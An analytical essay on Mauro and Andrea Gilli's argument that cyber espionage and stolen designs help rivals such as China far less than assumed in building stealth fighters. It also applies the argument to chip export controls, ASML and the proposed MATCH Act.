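# Mauro Gilli on cyber espionage and technology theft in US-China competition

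## Why a stolen design is not enough: Gilli's argument

Mauro Gilli is Professor of Military Strategy and Technology at the Hertie School, a public policy school in Berlin. From 2016 to 2025 he was a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich, Switzerland's federal institute of technology. He studies how states develop weapons and how they spy on one another's. He does much of his research with his identical twin, Andrea Gilli, a lecturer at the University of St Andrews and formerly a senior researcher at the NATO Defense College. Much of their work concerns cyber espionage, which means breaking into computer networks to copy secret information, in this case mainly technical designs and data.

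Gilli and Gilli's main statement of this argument is *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), published in the journal *International Security*. They argue that a country that steals the plans of a modern weapon still lacks most of what it needs to build it. It also needs factories, test sites and people with experience of similar projects, and very few countries have all of these for the most advanced weapons.

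### The advantage of backwardness

The brothers dispute the "advantage of backwardness", an idea they trace to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. It holds that latecomers catch up cheaply by copying what the leaders paid to develop. On this view, an imitator avoids much of the cost of research and the leader's mistakes, including projects that turn out to be impossible. It can then spend the savings on improving the copy.

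In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships were British-built. Japan bought foreign models, analysed and tested them exhaustively, and by 1912–13 was commissioning battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Theorists of international politics have largely treated such cases of successful copying as the rule. Kenneth Waltz expected the major powers' weapons to end up much alike, and Michael Horowitz wrote that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019).

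The internet seemed to make copying even cheaper. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, warned of "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Raw Story's report on his warning, *NSA chief hackers causing the greatest transfer of wealth in history* (2012), also quotes the estimates he relied on. One of them, from the security firm Symantec, put the cost of intellectual-property theft to US companies at $250 billion a year. Such figures describe the owners' losses, while the Gillis examine how much the thief gained.

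They begin by asking why any state pays for military innovation if copying is so easy that it could wait for a rival to do the work. They answer that imitation is worthwhile only under two conditions. The imitator must be able to acquire, fairly cheaply, the means of turning foreign designs into a working machine, and the innovator's know-how must spread to the imitator without much difficulty. Both conditions held around 1900, but they have become harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex.

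### What complexity does

In the 1930s a combat aircraft had hundreds of components. By the 1950s it had tens of thousands, and by the 2010s it had 300,000. Software grew faster. The F-4 Phantom II of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 of 2006 had 1.7 million, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

Each added part can interfere with the others. A machine of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 500 parts make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never come near each other, but the arithmetic shows why problems can grow much faster than the number of parts. Code behaves in a similar way. In *Military Technology*, a short analysis for ETH Zurich from February 2019, Gilli and Gilli cite a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines for the US aerospace industry in 2000, which they consider very low. At that rate, the F-4 would have carried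 about six defects and the F-35 about 33,000. The fix for one defect may also be incompatible with the fix for another.

The parts also tolerate less error than they used to. In a modern jet engine, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect whether the whole system works. Weapons now operate in harsher conditions too. The SR-71 Blackbird, a US spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound, heated up to more than 600°F (about 315°C) in flight. Its maker, Lockheed, had to develop special fuel, sealants, paints, wiring and hydraulic fluid before the plane could fly.

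Systems integration is the engineering work of making many advanced components function together in one machine. Buyers of good components still have to do this work. More than 75 per cent of the components in Aegis, the US Navy's missile-defence system, rely on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Navy fielded Aegis in 1983. When France, Germany, Italy and Britain decided in the 1990s to develop a similar system, they needed two decades.

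### The means to use foreign knowledge

A country needs laboratories, factories, test sites, skilled staff and past experience before it can use foreign knowledge. Scholars of innovation call these its absorptive capacity. A century ago, an industrial power already had most of them in its civilian industry. Rolls-Royce, a carmaker, started building aircraft engines during the First World War and was delivering a reliable one within a year.

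The brothers' main historical case is the German answer to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all existing battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany then had little more than a decade of experience in warship production, and its naval command had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still caught up in three to five years. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as effective as eight-inch British plate, and the German chemical industry supplied more advanced propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot almost equally well, with 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hitting their targets.

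That kind of borrowing from civilian industry has become rare. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to make a stealth aircraft lose its protection from radar, and hardly any commercial factory works to such a standard or has a reason to. Shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their best productivity. The most demanding jobs in submarine design take a doctorate and at least ten years of practice. Machinery can also be an obstacle. Soviet engineers obtained the method for making quiet US submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to follow it.

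Wealth and civilian high technology have not been enough by themselves either. Japan had plenty of both in the 1980s and 1990s, as well as several decades of joint weapons production with the United States. Yet its F-2 fighter, developed from the American F-16C, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much to produce.

### Knowledge that stays with people

A determined government can slowly buy the equipment and training it lacks, but the brothers also argue that much of the knowledge itself has become tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and cannot fully write it down. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors concluded that in military technology "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Early mass production methods, by contrast, could be written down. In the 1910s the Ford Motor Company let writers publish any part of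 its methods, and other industries learned the assembly line from books and articles.

Gilli and Gilli give three reasons for the change. One is the number of judgement calls involved. Engineers rely on experience to choose between alternative designs, materials, suppliers and manufacturing methods, and every choice involves a trade-off. An employee with thirty years in manufacturing may recognise that one design detail will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Some choices also depend on local circumstances, such as what a particular supplier could deliver or which fault the team could fix without redesigning the aircraft. A foreign engineer who reads the finished plans sees the choices but not the reasons for them, and may mistake a sensible compromise for an error.

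Trial and error is another. Teams of designers, engineers and workers repeatedly build, test and adjust prototypes, learning what works in no particular order. Little of what they learn can be reduced to general rules, so the knowledge stays with those who took part. Computer-aided design has not removed the need for trial and error. Software failed to predict an aerodynamic problem in the F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, and its manufacturer had to rely on its engineers' experience and long testing in wind tunnels and in flight to fix it. The brothers extended the point to artificial intelligence, which they thought could complement human intuition but not replace it. They were judging the AI of 2019, and progress since then has made that judgement much less secure.

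Even careful design documents leave out things that engineers and technicians understand. In a modern weapon, the missing detail can be as small as the weight of a fastener or the chemistry of a rubber valve, and a single gap can delay a copy for years.

### Why one defector is not enough

A spy service that tried to get round all this by recruiting the people who hold the knowledge would gain only a little from each of them. The Gillis call such know-how organisational because it is spread across many people in a firm, none of whom has all of it. In the age of lone inventors, a country could gain a technology when one man emigrated, as Nikola Tesla did.

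The career of Clarence "Kelly" Johnson shows how that changed. Johnson ran Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret projects, and took a leading role in designing the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes. When his division began work on the stealth aircraft that became the F-117, he believed its awkward shape would never fly. He was right about the aerodynamics, but the aircraft flew because software automatically corrected its flight within microseconds. That software came out of more than twenty years of work by dozens of people in another field.

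Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and developing it took more. More than 6,000 worked on the F-35. In a March 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady for *The Diplomat*, Andrea Gilli said that a country can no longer reproduce a technology by kidnapping one key engineer, as happens in so many action films. The argument is weaker against a rival that hires whole teams or receives them by agreement, because know-how does move when enough people move with it. By the brothers' own account, Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble Su-27 fighters and to make key materials for them.

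### Fogbank

If the argument is right, even the inventor of a technology should have trouble remaking it once the people who knew how are gone. The Gillis' example is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on US submarine-launched missiles. They write that the US Navy repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank because few records of the process survived and almost all the experts had left, and that succeeding took ten years and more than $90 million.

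*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a less dramatic picture. It confirms that records were missing and staff had left. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, knew of the risk when the refurbishment of the W76 began in 2000. The agency planned a new factory, practice runs in an old pilot plant and research on a substitute material, but carried out none of this properly. The factory opened about a year late, the final batches of Fogbank proved faulty in March 2007, and a crash programme to fix them failed. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

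GAO puts the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby. The brothers' higher figure may come from counting the substitute twice. GAO also lays much of the blame on management and notes that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the factory.

Still, one of the management errors fits the Gillis' thesis well. In 2000 the NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank partly because it had made the material before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. (The Gillis credit that line to GAO, which was quoting the NNSA.) In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency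 insisted that it never lost the recipe but granted that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated rebuilding production.

The brothers leave out a detail that suggests having the recipe may not have helped much. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relates an account published in 2009 by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, ran it in a modern plant and got a purer material than the original. The warhead needed the missing impurity, so they had to revise the process to put it back. This is much better evidence for tacit knowledge than the cost figures are, because staff followed the records and still got the wrong product.

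The United States did succeed, about eight years after it decided to restart production. The overrun was also small compared with the roughly $2.1 billion the NNSA estimates it spent refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008. A country can therefore rebuild lost know-how, at least if it still has its laboratories, a pilot plant and some of its records, but a foreign thief would usually start with less.

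### The Soviet Concorde

The Soviet Union was in that weaker position when it obtained designs for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. Its own airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, looked so similar that Western journalists nicknamed it "Concordski". But Gilli and Gilli write that it was deficient in many respects, because Soviet industry lacked the experience to understand the designs and the means to reproduce Western materials and processes.

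The brothers place the theft in the 1970s, but the Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde, so any designs that shaped its airframe must have been stolen earlier. The Tu-144 also shows that a full or partial copy can fly on time and still disappoint. They give the case only a few sentences and don't name any particular system that fell short, so it illustrates their argument but doesn't really test it.

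Spain cooperated extensively with France on submarines before developing its own, the S-80, and so had more help than any spy could get. When the project was almost complete, Spanish engineers found that the boat was out of balance and would not be able to resurface after a dive. Spain had to lengthen the hull and enlarge its docks to fit it.

### What the stolen file leaves out

In the *Diplomat* interview, Gady asked whether fears about Chinese cyber espionage were overblown. Mauro Gilli replied that the usual account had largely exaggerated how much espionage helps in producing advanced weapons. He said that a stolen design does not contain all the technical details and may be out of date. Some of its instructions may be counterintuitive, incomprehensible or hard to carry out. It may also leave out how the parts fit together or how to produce certain materials.

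He also listed mistakes small enough to slip through such gaps and still cause a catastrophe: impurities in the casting of a turbine blade, cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, or too much chloroform in the water that rinses a new weld. In his most telling example, a perfect component may resist corrosion less well because of the electrochemical potential between it and the component next to it. A machine can therefore fail even if its parts are made exactly to accurate drawings.

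Gilli told Gady that the objection he and his brother hear most often comes from political scientists, who argue that a state with enough political will can find a way. He answers that some production techniques take long experience to master, however badly a government wants the result. But he said it is still "much better" to have foreign designs than not to have them, and that imitation has become far more difficult but not impossible. In the 2019 article, the brothers also deny that China or anyone else is destined to fail. They rule out catching up easily, at a fraction of the leader's cost and time, and test that claim on the J-20, China's stealth fighter.

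The claim covers complex machines such as fighters and submarines. It is weaker when a rival doesn't need a copy, since a missile that threatens an aircraft carrier costs a tiny fraction of what the carrier does. Mauro Gilli called this a valid objection when Gady raised it. But he pointed out that China has kept building its own carriers, fighters and attack submarines, which suggests to him that Beijing does not think missiles are enough.

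## The test case: China's stealth fighters, then and now

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany set out to match HMS Dreadnought. Since the late 1990s, China has been working on a stealth fighter to match the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. Andrea Gilli told Gady that both countries were rising great powers trying to build the most important weapons of their time. He added that since the J-20 appeared, defence experts in the United States and East Asia had been obsessed with whether China had caught up.

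### An easy case for the other side

The brothers picked China because the view they dispute should easily hold there. Horowitz, for instance, had warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". If theft and globalisation speed up copying, the effect should be clearest in the country that has relied most on both. If it doesn't appear there, there is little reason to expect it in other countries.

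China had better conditions than Germany in many ways. Its economy grew by 3,092 per cent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 per cent for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Its military spending rose roughly tenfold, from $23 billion to $228 billion, while Germany's doubled. The German navy competed for money with an army that expected to fight France and Russia, whereas China has faced no serious threat on land since the Soviet Union collapsed. Most of the world's big makers of jet engines, airliners and avionics (an aircraft's electronics) had also set up in China.

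But growth rates don't show how rich a country is. An economy that can grow thirty-twofold in 26 years must have started out very poor, while Germany in 1906 already had Krupp's steelworks and a superb chemical industry. The Gillis treat the two countries as starting from similarly low levels, because Germany lagged in battleships and China could build only old Soviet aircraft designs. A sceptic could reply that China was slower because it started further behind, so its slowness is weak evidence that stealth fighters are harder to copy than battleships. The brothers' best evidence against that objection is Japan's F-2 fighter, which was disappointing even though Japan was rich.

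### How Germany caught up

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, did much to slow its progress. He resisted more capable battleships because he feared that their higher cost would lose him the political coalition behind his building programme. He also obstructed German research on turbines, which gave Dreadnought its speed. German yards had known since 1903 about the idea of a battleship armed only with big guns, but they kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905. Until 1910 the navy designed its fire control, the equipment for aiming guns, for fights at about 6,000 yards, but by 1916 fleets were fighting at 12,000 to 20,000 yards.

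Germany still caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11 even German companies without a foreign partner were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. The German navy bought a British rangefinder, considered the best available, to compare with its own new device and found the two performed about equally. By 1915 the German equipment was as accurate at 20,000 yards as a British nine-foot rangefinder was at 15,000 or 16,000.

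Germany owed very little of this to espionage. It had limited access to British technology and often ignored what it did learn. The case shows how quickly an industrial country could once match a rival's best ship largely on its own, but not how much stolen plans help.

### Fifty terabytes

China had far more foreign technology and expertise to draw on. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers got into Pentagon servers and gained access to some fifty terabytes of data, including designs and blueprints of US stealth fighters. China recruited engineers and scientists who had worked for Western aerospace organisations, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It also had access to Rolls-Royce turbofan engines in the 1970s, Israeli weapon-making know-how in the 1980s and, through Pakistan, American F-16s. Russia later licensed it to produce the Su-27.

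For cyber theft in particular, the J-20 is a less easy case than it looks because of the dates of the hacks, which the Gilli brothers don't dwell on. China launched the J-20 programme in the late 1990s and tested the aircraft in 2010, so the first haul came most of a decade into the work and the last came after the tests had begun. The Gillis themselves stress that early design choices largely determine how well a weapon performs. Files that arrive halfway through can still help with components and manufacturing, but they are less likely to change the basic shape of an aircraft.

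Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20, which China commissioned in 2017, inferior to the F-22. They wrote that features on its sides and rear make it much easier for radar and heat sensors to detect. It also has canards, small wings in front of the main ones, which help with stability but reflect more radar from the front. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to Robert Farley, a professor who had criticised their article in the same magazine, the brothers suggested that China's designers may have had to settle for a shape that was easier to fly if their flight-control software wasn't good enough to steady a stealthier one. Weakness in one field, such as software, can therefore prevent a country from using good drawings in another.

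Engines gave China the most trouble. It spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing one for its combat aircraft. Early J-20 prototypes flew with underpowered Russian engines, and the first aircraft in service had older Chinese ones. Neither could sustain supersonic flight efficiently or swivel its thrust to help the aircraft turn, both of which the F-22's engines can do. The engine China wanted for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and according to an anonymous source, Chinese engineers still had not found the main cause in 2018. That November, three of the four J-20s that performed at the Zhuhai air show, where China presents its best aircraft, had Russian engines again.

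Older Chinese fighters had similar problems. At one point the engines of the J-11, a version of the Su-27, reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty flight hours, compared with four hundred for the Russian original. The J-15, a naval fighter that China reverse-engineered from another Russian design, could carry only half its fuel or only four missiles when taking off from a carrier's ski-jump.

The case is weaker on electronics because the Gillis had little information about the J-20's radar or its data fusion, the software that combines readings from different sensors into one picture. They relied on Chinese media reports of trouble with the jet's flight-control software and reasoned that a country struggling with the easier software had probably not mastered the harder kind. The inference is sensible, but nobody had tested it against the aircraft.

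### The cost and the time

To show how little China saved, the brothers compare the prices of the two fighters. They use an estimate by the analysts Gabe Collins and Andrew Erickson, who thought it reasonable to assume that a J-20 costs $100–120 million, against about $143 million for an F-22. The Gillis miscalculate the saving as 14 to 20 per cent, when these prices give 16 to 30 per cent.

The larger problem is that unit price is a poor measure of what copying saves. An imitator hopes to avoid research and development costs, which may barely show up in the price of one more aircraft. A Chinese fighter might also be cheaper simply because Chinese workers earn less.

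Development time is a better measure. The F-22 took about twenty years from project start to operational service, and the J-20 took about as long to reach a commissioning that the Gillis considered premature. This comparison gives no clear sign that theft saved time. But the United States had already built the F-117, while China started from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, so copying could have helped China advance further in the same time.

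The brothers also ask how a more capable imitator would have done, using the United States itself as their example. It stopped producing the F-22 in 2011. Six years later the US Air Force commissioned a study, which estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, or a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. The United States had every blueprint and the most experienced aerospace industry in the world, so the estimate is good evidence that building aircraft takes more than drawings. But it doesn't separate the cost of lost know-how from that of tools, factories and suppliers, and a determined government could afford to pay a quarter more.

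### Where there is a will

In reply to political scientists who stress political will, Mauro Gilli pointed to the engines. He told Gady that China had worked on engines of this type since the 1980s and invested more than $20 billion over the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests and its engineers couldn't work out why. (The 2019 article documents one explosion, in 2015.) He thinks his critics generalise from Imperial Germany and the early Soviet Union, which caught up when weapons were simpler. By the 1970s the Soviet approach no longer worked.

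This is a good answer to anyone who expects money and determination to bring quick results, but it does little to rebut the claim that they work eventually. The brothers don't really dispute that claim. In the same interview, Andrea Gilli said that some countries might catch up with time.

Farley granted that China was behind the United States in stealth but pointed out that it was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied that the slow spread of stealth is what deserves attention. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, American engineering professors have published technical insights since the 1980s, and both Russia and China examined the F-117 from Serbia. Yet thirty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service, no country except the United States had a bomber like the B-2 or a fighter like the F-22.

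The Gillis added that a stealth fighter slightly inferior to the best may be worth comparatively little. Since tiny defects can reveal a stealth aircraft, the final improvements are the most expensive and the most important. A weaker air force can compensate with electronic warfare or clever tactics, as Serbia did in 1999, but the Gillis saw little sign that China had chosen to do this. The J-20 had no cannon for close combat and lacked the engine power to manoeuvre well, so they concluded that China was trying to beat the United States at stealth.

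Their reply is convincing for a fight between the J-20 and the F-22, but less convincing if China fights anyone other than the United States. Even against the United States, it assumes that quality decides the outcome. Kazianis (2026), in *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat US Military*, argues for the importance of numbers using an equation from 1916. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of their number, so a side outnumbered three to one would need aircraft nine times better to match its enemy. However, the model assumes that all the aircraft on both sides can find and shoot at each other, which stealth is designed to prevent.

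### What China has built since

The Gillis were judging a fighter that had just entered service. By January 2025, according to The National Interest's *China Has a Sixth-Gen Fighter* (2025), China had become the second country, after the United States, to operate two distinct stealth fighters. The newer one is the J-35. In September 2025, Janes reported that the Chinese military had released footage of the J-35's naval version taking off from the aircraft carrier Fujian. The footage also showed the J-15T, a new version of the J-15, which the Gillis had described as so troubled that China was looking to replace it.

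In December 2024, China began testing two tailless fighters, which analysts call the J-36 and J-50. According to the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, quoted in Def-Geopolitics' *Pentagon assessment details Chinese advances in sixth-generation fighters* (2025), both are at an early stage of development and could enter service by 2035. No country had a tailless fighter in service for China to copy. Theft could still have played a part, since the United States had reportedly flown secret demonstrators of its own next fighter as early as 2019, as Asia Times notes. But China's progress depends less on stolen plans as it does more of its own design work.

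The Pentagon also thinks a new Chinese radar plane, the KJ-3000, will probably be the first in the world with "digital radar". The term is vague and the KJ-3000 isn't a fighter, but a possible world first counts against the Gillis' low opinion of Chinese avionics.

Their opinion of Chinese engines has held up better. The Pentagon expects "gradual" progress as China works through the technical barriers that have long delayed its most advanced engines. China has spent decades and many billions of dollars on the work, but the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that China has still sought Russian technology for its combat aircraft, especially engines, and that Russia has been reluctant to provide it.

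Some evidence also suggests that China misreads what it learns about American aircraft. In *China studied US stealth aircraft — and learned the wrong lessons*, Peck (2026) reports that a US Air Force researcher found that Chinese assessments of American stealth "diverge from technical reality and operational practice". This fits the Gillis' argument that outsiders see a design without the reasoning behind it. But China could misjudge American aircraft and still be able to build its own, and the US Air Force is not a neutral judge.

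People who follow the Chinese military closely have instead generally underestimated the pace of change, according to a former Australian intelligence analyst writing for the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney. The analyst could not recall a more dramatic year than 2025. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026) reported that China was due to show an unusually large and advanced arsenal at the show in December 2026, partly to promote exports. At the 2018 show, most of its J-20s had Russian engines.

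All this counts heavily against the expectation that the American lead would last. The 2019 article did not promise that it would, but it did suggest that the US advantage was safe for some time, and it quoted experts who saw poor near-term prospects for Chinese engines. Mauro Gilli also told Gady that following the Americans towards ever more complex aircraft might be "a hell of a ride" for China and Russia, but China has managed better than his tone suggested.

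The progress is much weaker evidence against the Gillis' central claim that copying is slow and expensive. China needed more than 25 years from the start of the J-20 programme to reach its present position, and it paid for laboratories, factories and failed engines, which are the costs the Gillis said an imitator could not avoid. Their theory may be hard to disprove, because slow success and continued failure both seem to fit it, but a fast, cheap copy would count against it. If China had developed the J-35 in half the time and at half the cost of the F-35, for example, the theory would have a serious problem. Even then, China's experience with the J-20 would explain some of the savings in time and money.

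### The comparison nobody can make

Many people are sure that theft was decisive in China's development of stealth fighters. Honrada (2026), in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China's rival J-35*, argues that failures in the American supply chain and decades of Chinese espionage helped the newer J-35. James Anderson, a former acting US under secretary of defense for policy, says espionage significantly advanced the J-20 and saved China time and resources. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* reports his view but rates the J-20 below both the F-22 and the F-35.

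Anderson and the Gillis can both be right, because he compares China with a China that stole nothing, while they compare it with the United States. Nobody can observe how China would have done without theft. It might have fielded a stealth fighter five years later, built a worse one, or spent more to reach the same point.

The design of the brothers' test makes this harder to settle. They chose China because it had every advantage at once: stolen data, foreign investment, Russian and Israeli help, and ample money. If China had failed completely, they could have concluded that all of these together were not enough. Since it has partly succeeded, nobody can say which of them was responsible. Money is a strong candidate. A Washington consultancy found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending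 surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

Comparing different parts of the same aircraft partly gets round the problem. China has had foreign jet engines to study since the 1970s and has kept buying more to take apart, yet it still does worse with engines than with airframes. This suggests that foreign designs help least where production depends most on practice, as the Gillis would predict. But nobody outside the two governments knows how much of the stolen data concerned engines. If the hackers took mostly airframe designs, the same pattern would suggest that theft works fairly well.

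## What the argument implies for export controls and chips

From the late 1960s until 1985, the US Navy communications specialist John Walker and his spy ring sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union. The secrets included information on quiet submarine propellers, but Gilli and Gilli point out that the Soviets could not use it because their milling machines were not accurate enough.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled mills that could cut the curved blades of a large propeller. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed which exports to withhold from communist countries. Toshiba Machine got its Japanese export licence by describing the mills as a simpler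 model, and the deal stayed secret until 1985, when a man who had worked on it for a trading company wrote to CoCom.

US officials blamed the sale for a new generation of quieter Soviet submarines with more certainty than the evidence supports, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the mills arrived, and the propeller is only one source of a submarine's noise. Still, the Soviet Union went to a lot of trouble to buy machines for a part it already had information about. In such a case, export controls on tools can protect a technology even after information about it has leaked.

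When Gady asked about 3D printing, Andrea Gilli said that standardised machines working from fully written-out instructions might make some components easier to reproduce, but that the hardest ones still need specialised machine tools, casting procedures and materials.

Neither brother appears to have taken a public position on chip export controls, so applying their argument to chips is an inference from what they wrote about weapons. Their advice to governments focuses more on investment than on denying technology to rivals. In *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, a policy brief for the NATO Defense College, Gilli and Gilli (2019) recommend more targeted defence spending, better use of each ally's industrial specialities, and experiments with new technology.

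### What a chipmaker needs

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light, one layer at a time. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of these machines. Its most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The best of these, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer lines.

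The Gillis' argument implies that chip design files are the least valuable thing a rival could steal. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, already had good chip designers when US controls cut it off from the foreign factories that made its best chips. Drawings of an EUV machine would be worth more, but the machine has about 100,000 parts, and a thief would face the same problems as someone trying to build a fighter jet from its plans.

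A finished machine is far more useful than its drawings because the buyer benefits from the maker's know-how without having to learn it. But the machine needs maintenance, since parts wear out and optics and moving stages drift out of alignment. A country that can withhold spare parts and servicing therefore has some influence over machines it sold years ago, which it would not have over a stolen file.

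Experienced engineers are harder to replace than any single machine, provided enough of them move together. Production experience is the hardest to replace. An advanced chip can take a thousand or more manufacturing steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only about 37 per cent would survive. Cutting the failure rate to one in ten thousand would raise the share to about 90 per cent. Factories find such improvements mostly by running silicon through the production line and tracing what went wrong. Governments cannot confiscate that experience, but they can make it harder to gain by withholding machines and the people who maintain them.

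Chips differ from stealth fighters in two ways that should make catching up easier. A chip factory turns out thousands of silicon wafers a month, so its engineers get far more trials than people who build a few dozen aircraft a year. A slightly inferior chip is also still useful, since a customer can often buy more of them or accept a higher electricity bill, while a slightly inferior stealth aircraft may show up on radar. In their policy brief, the brothers say the difficulty is greatest for ships and aircraft that have to operate against an enemy, so their argument should hold less strongly for chips.

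### The current rules and the MATCH Act

Washington's broad chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and make high-end chips, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each run their own controls on chipmaking tools. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the American rules cover certain equipment for advanced processors and memory chips, with stricter licensing for particular Chinese companies and factories. Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands bans exports of EUV machines to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion machines.

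Under the Dutch rules, ASML needs a licence only to ship its more advanced immersion models to certain Chinese companies, so it can still serve part of the Chinese market, as van Gerven (2026) explains in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. It can also still service machines it has already sold. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect.

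The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of all immersion lithography machines to China and further restrict servicing there. It would also tighten restrictions on five Chinese chip companies, which MeriTalk lists as ChangXin Memory, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and Yangtze Memory. Allies would have 150 days to match the American rules. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment.

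The bill would also make the controls much harder to reverse. Any administration can loosen the current US rules without asking Congress, as Tom's Hardware points out, but relaxing a ban written into law would take another act of Congress.

The MATCH Act's sponsors say they want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools that they cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). That test fits the Gillis' reasoning well because it depends on what a rival can make, not on what it may already know. It also means the list of tools has to change as China learns to make more of them, which a fixed statute makes harder. The sponsors also want American toolmakers, which face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, to compete on equal terms.

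Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the US bill has gained support since press reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Banning exports of lithography machines would not stop a spy, but if the Gillis are right, it could reduce what the spy's employer can do with the information.

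The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Dutch lawmakers that the Netherlands had complained about them to both Congress and the US government, the South China Morning Post reported. In November the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" ahead of a summit on 2 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute, but Dutch media reported the same words. Jetten has since said he will appeal directly to Congress.

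China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. American firms also depend on customers in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together booked $19 billion of revenue there in 2025.

The Toshiba case supports the American complaint that one ally's exports can undo everyone else's restraint. But it also shows that controls depend on how carefully the exporting government checks. Japanese officials licensed the mills without noticing that the paperwork was false, and a government forced to impose controls has less reason to look closely. ASML's machines, parts and engineers are mostly outside American territory, so Washington would still need Dutch cooperation to know what was going where.

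### People who carry know-how

Controls on machines do not stop engineers from changing employers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded in November 2025 that insiders do the most damage in technology theft. This partly supports the Gillis' argument, because insiders can explain why a design looks as it does and which instructions to ignore, while a hacker who copies the file cannot. But many insiders are caught carrying files, and an insider who only copies documents provides no more than a hacker who steals the same ones.

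The October 2022 rule did address people by requiring American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain advanced Chinese chip factories. US toolmakers withdrew staff from China within days. Such a rule has limits, because most of ASML's engineers are not American and no democracy can easily forbid people to take a better-paid job abroad.

China appears to have exploited this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom received signing bonuses of $420,000 or more. The team also used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and it lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers struggled to obtain optics as precise as those of the German supplier Zeiss.

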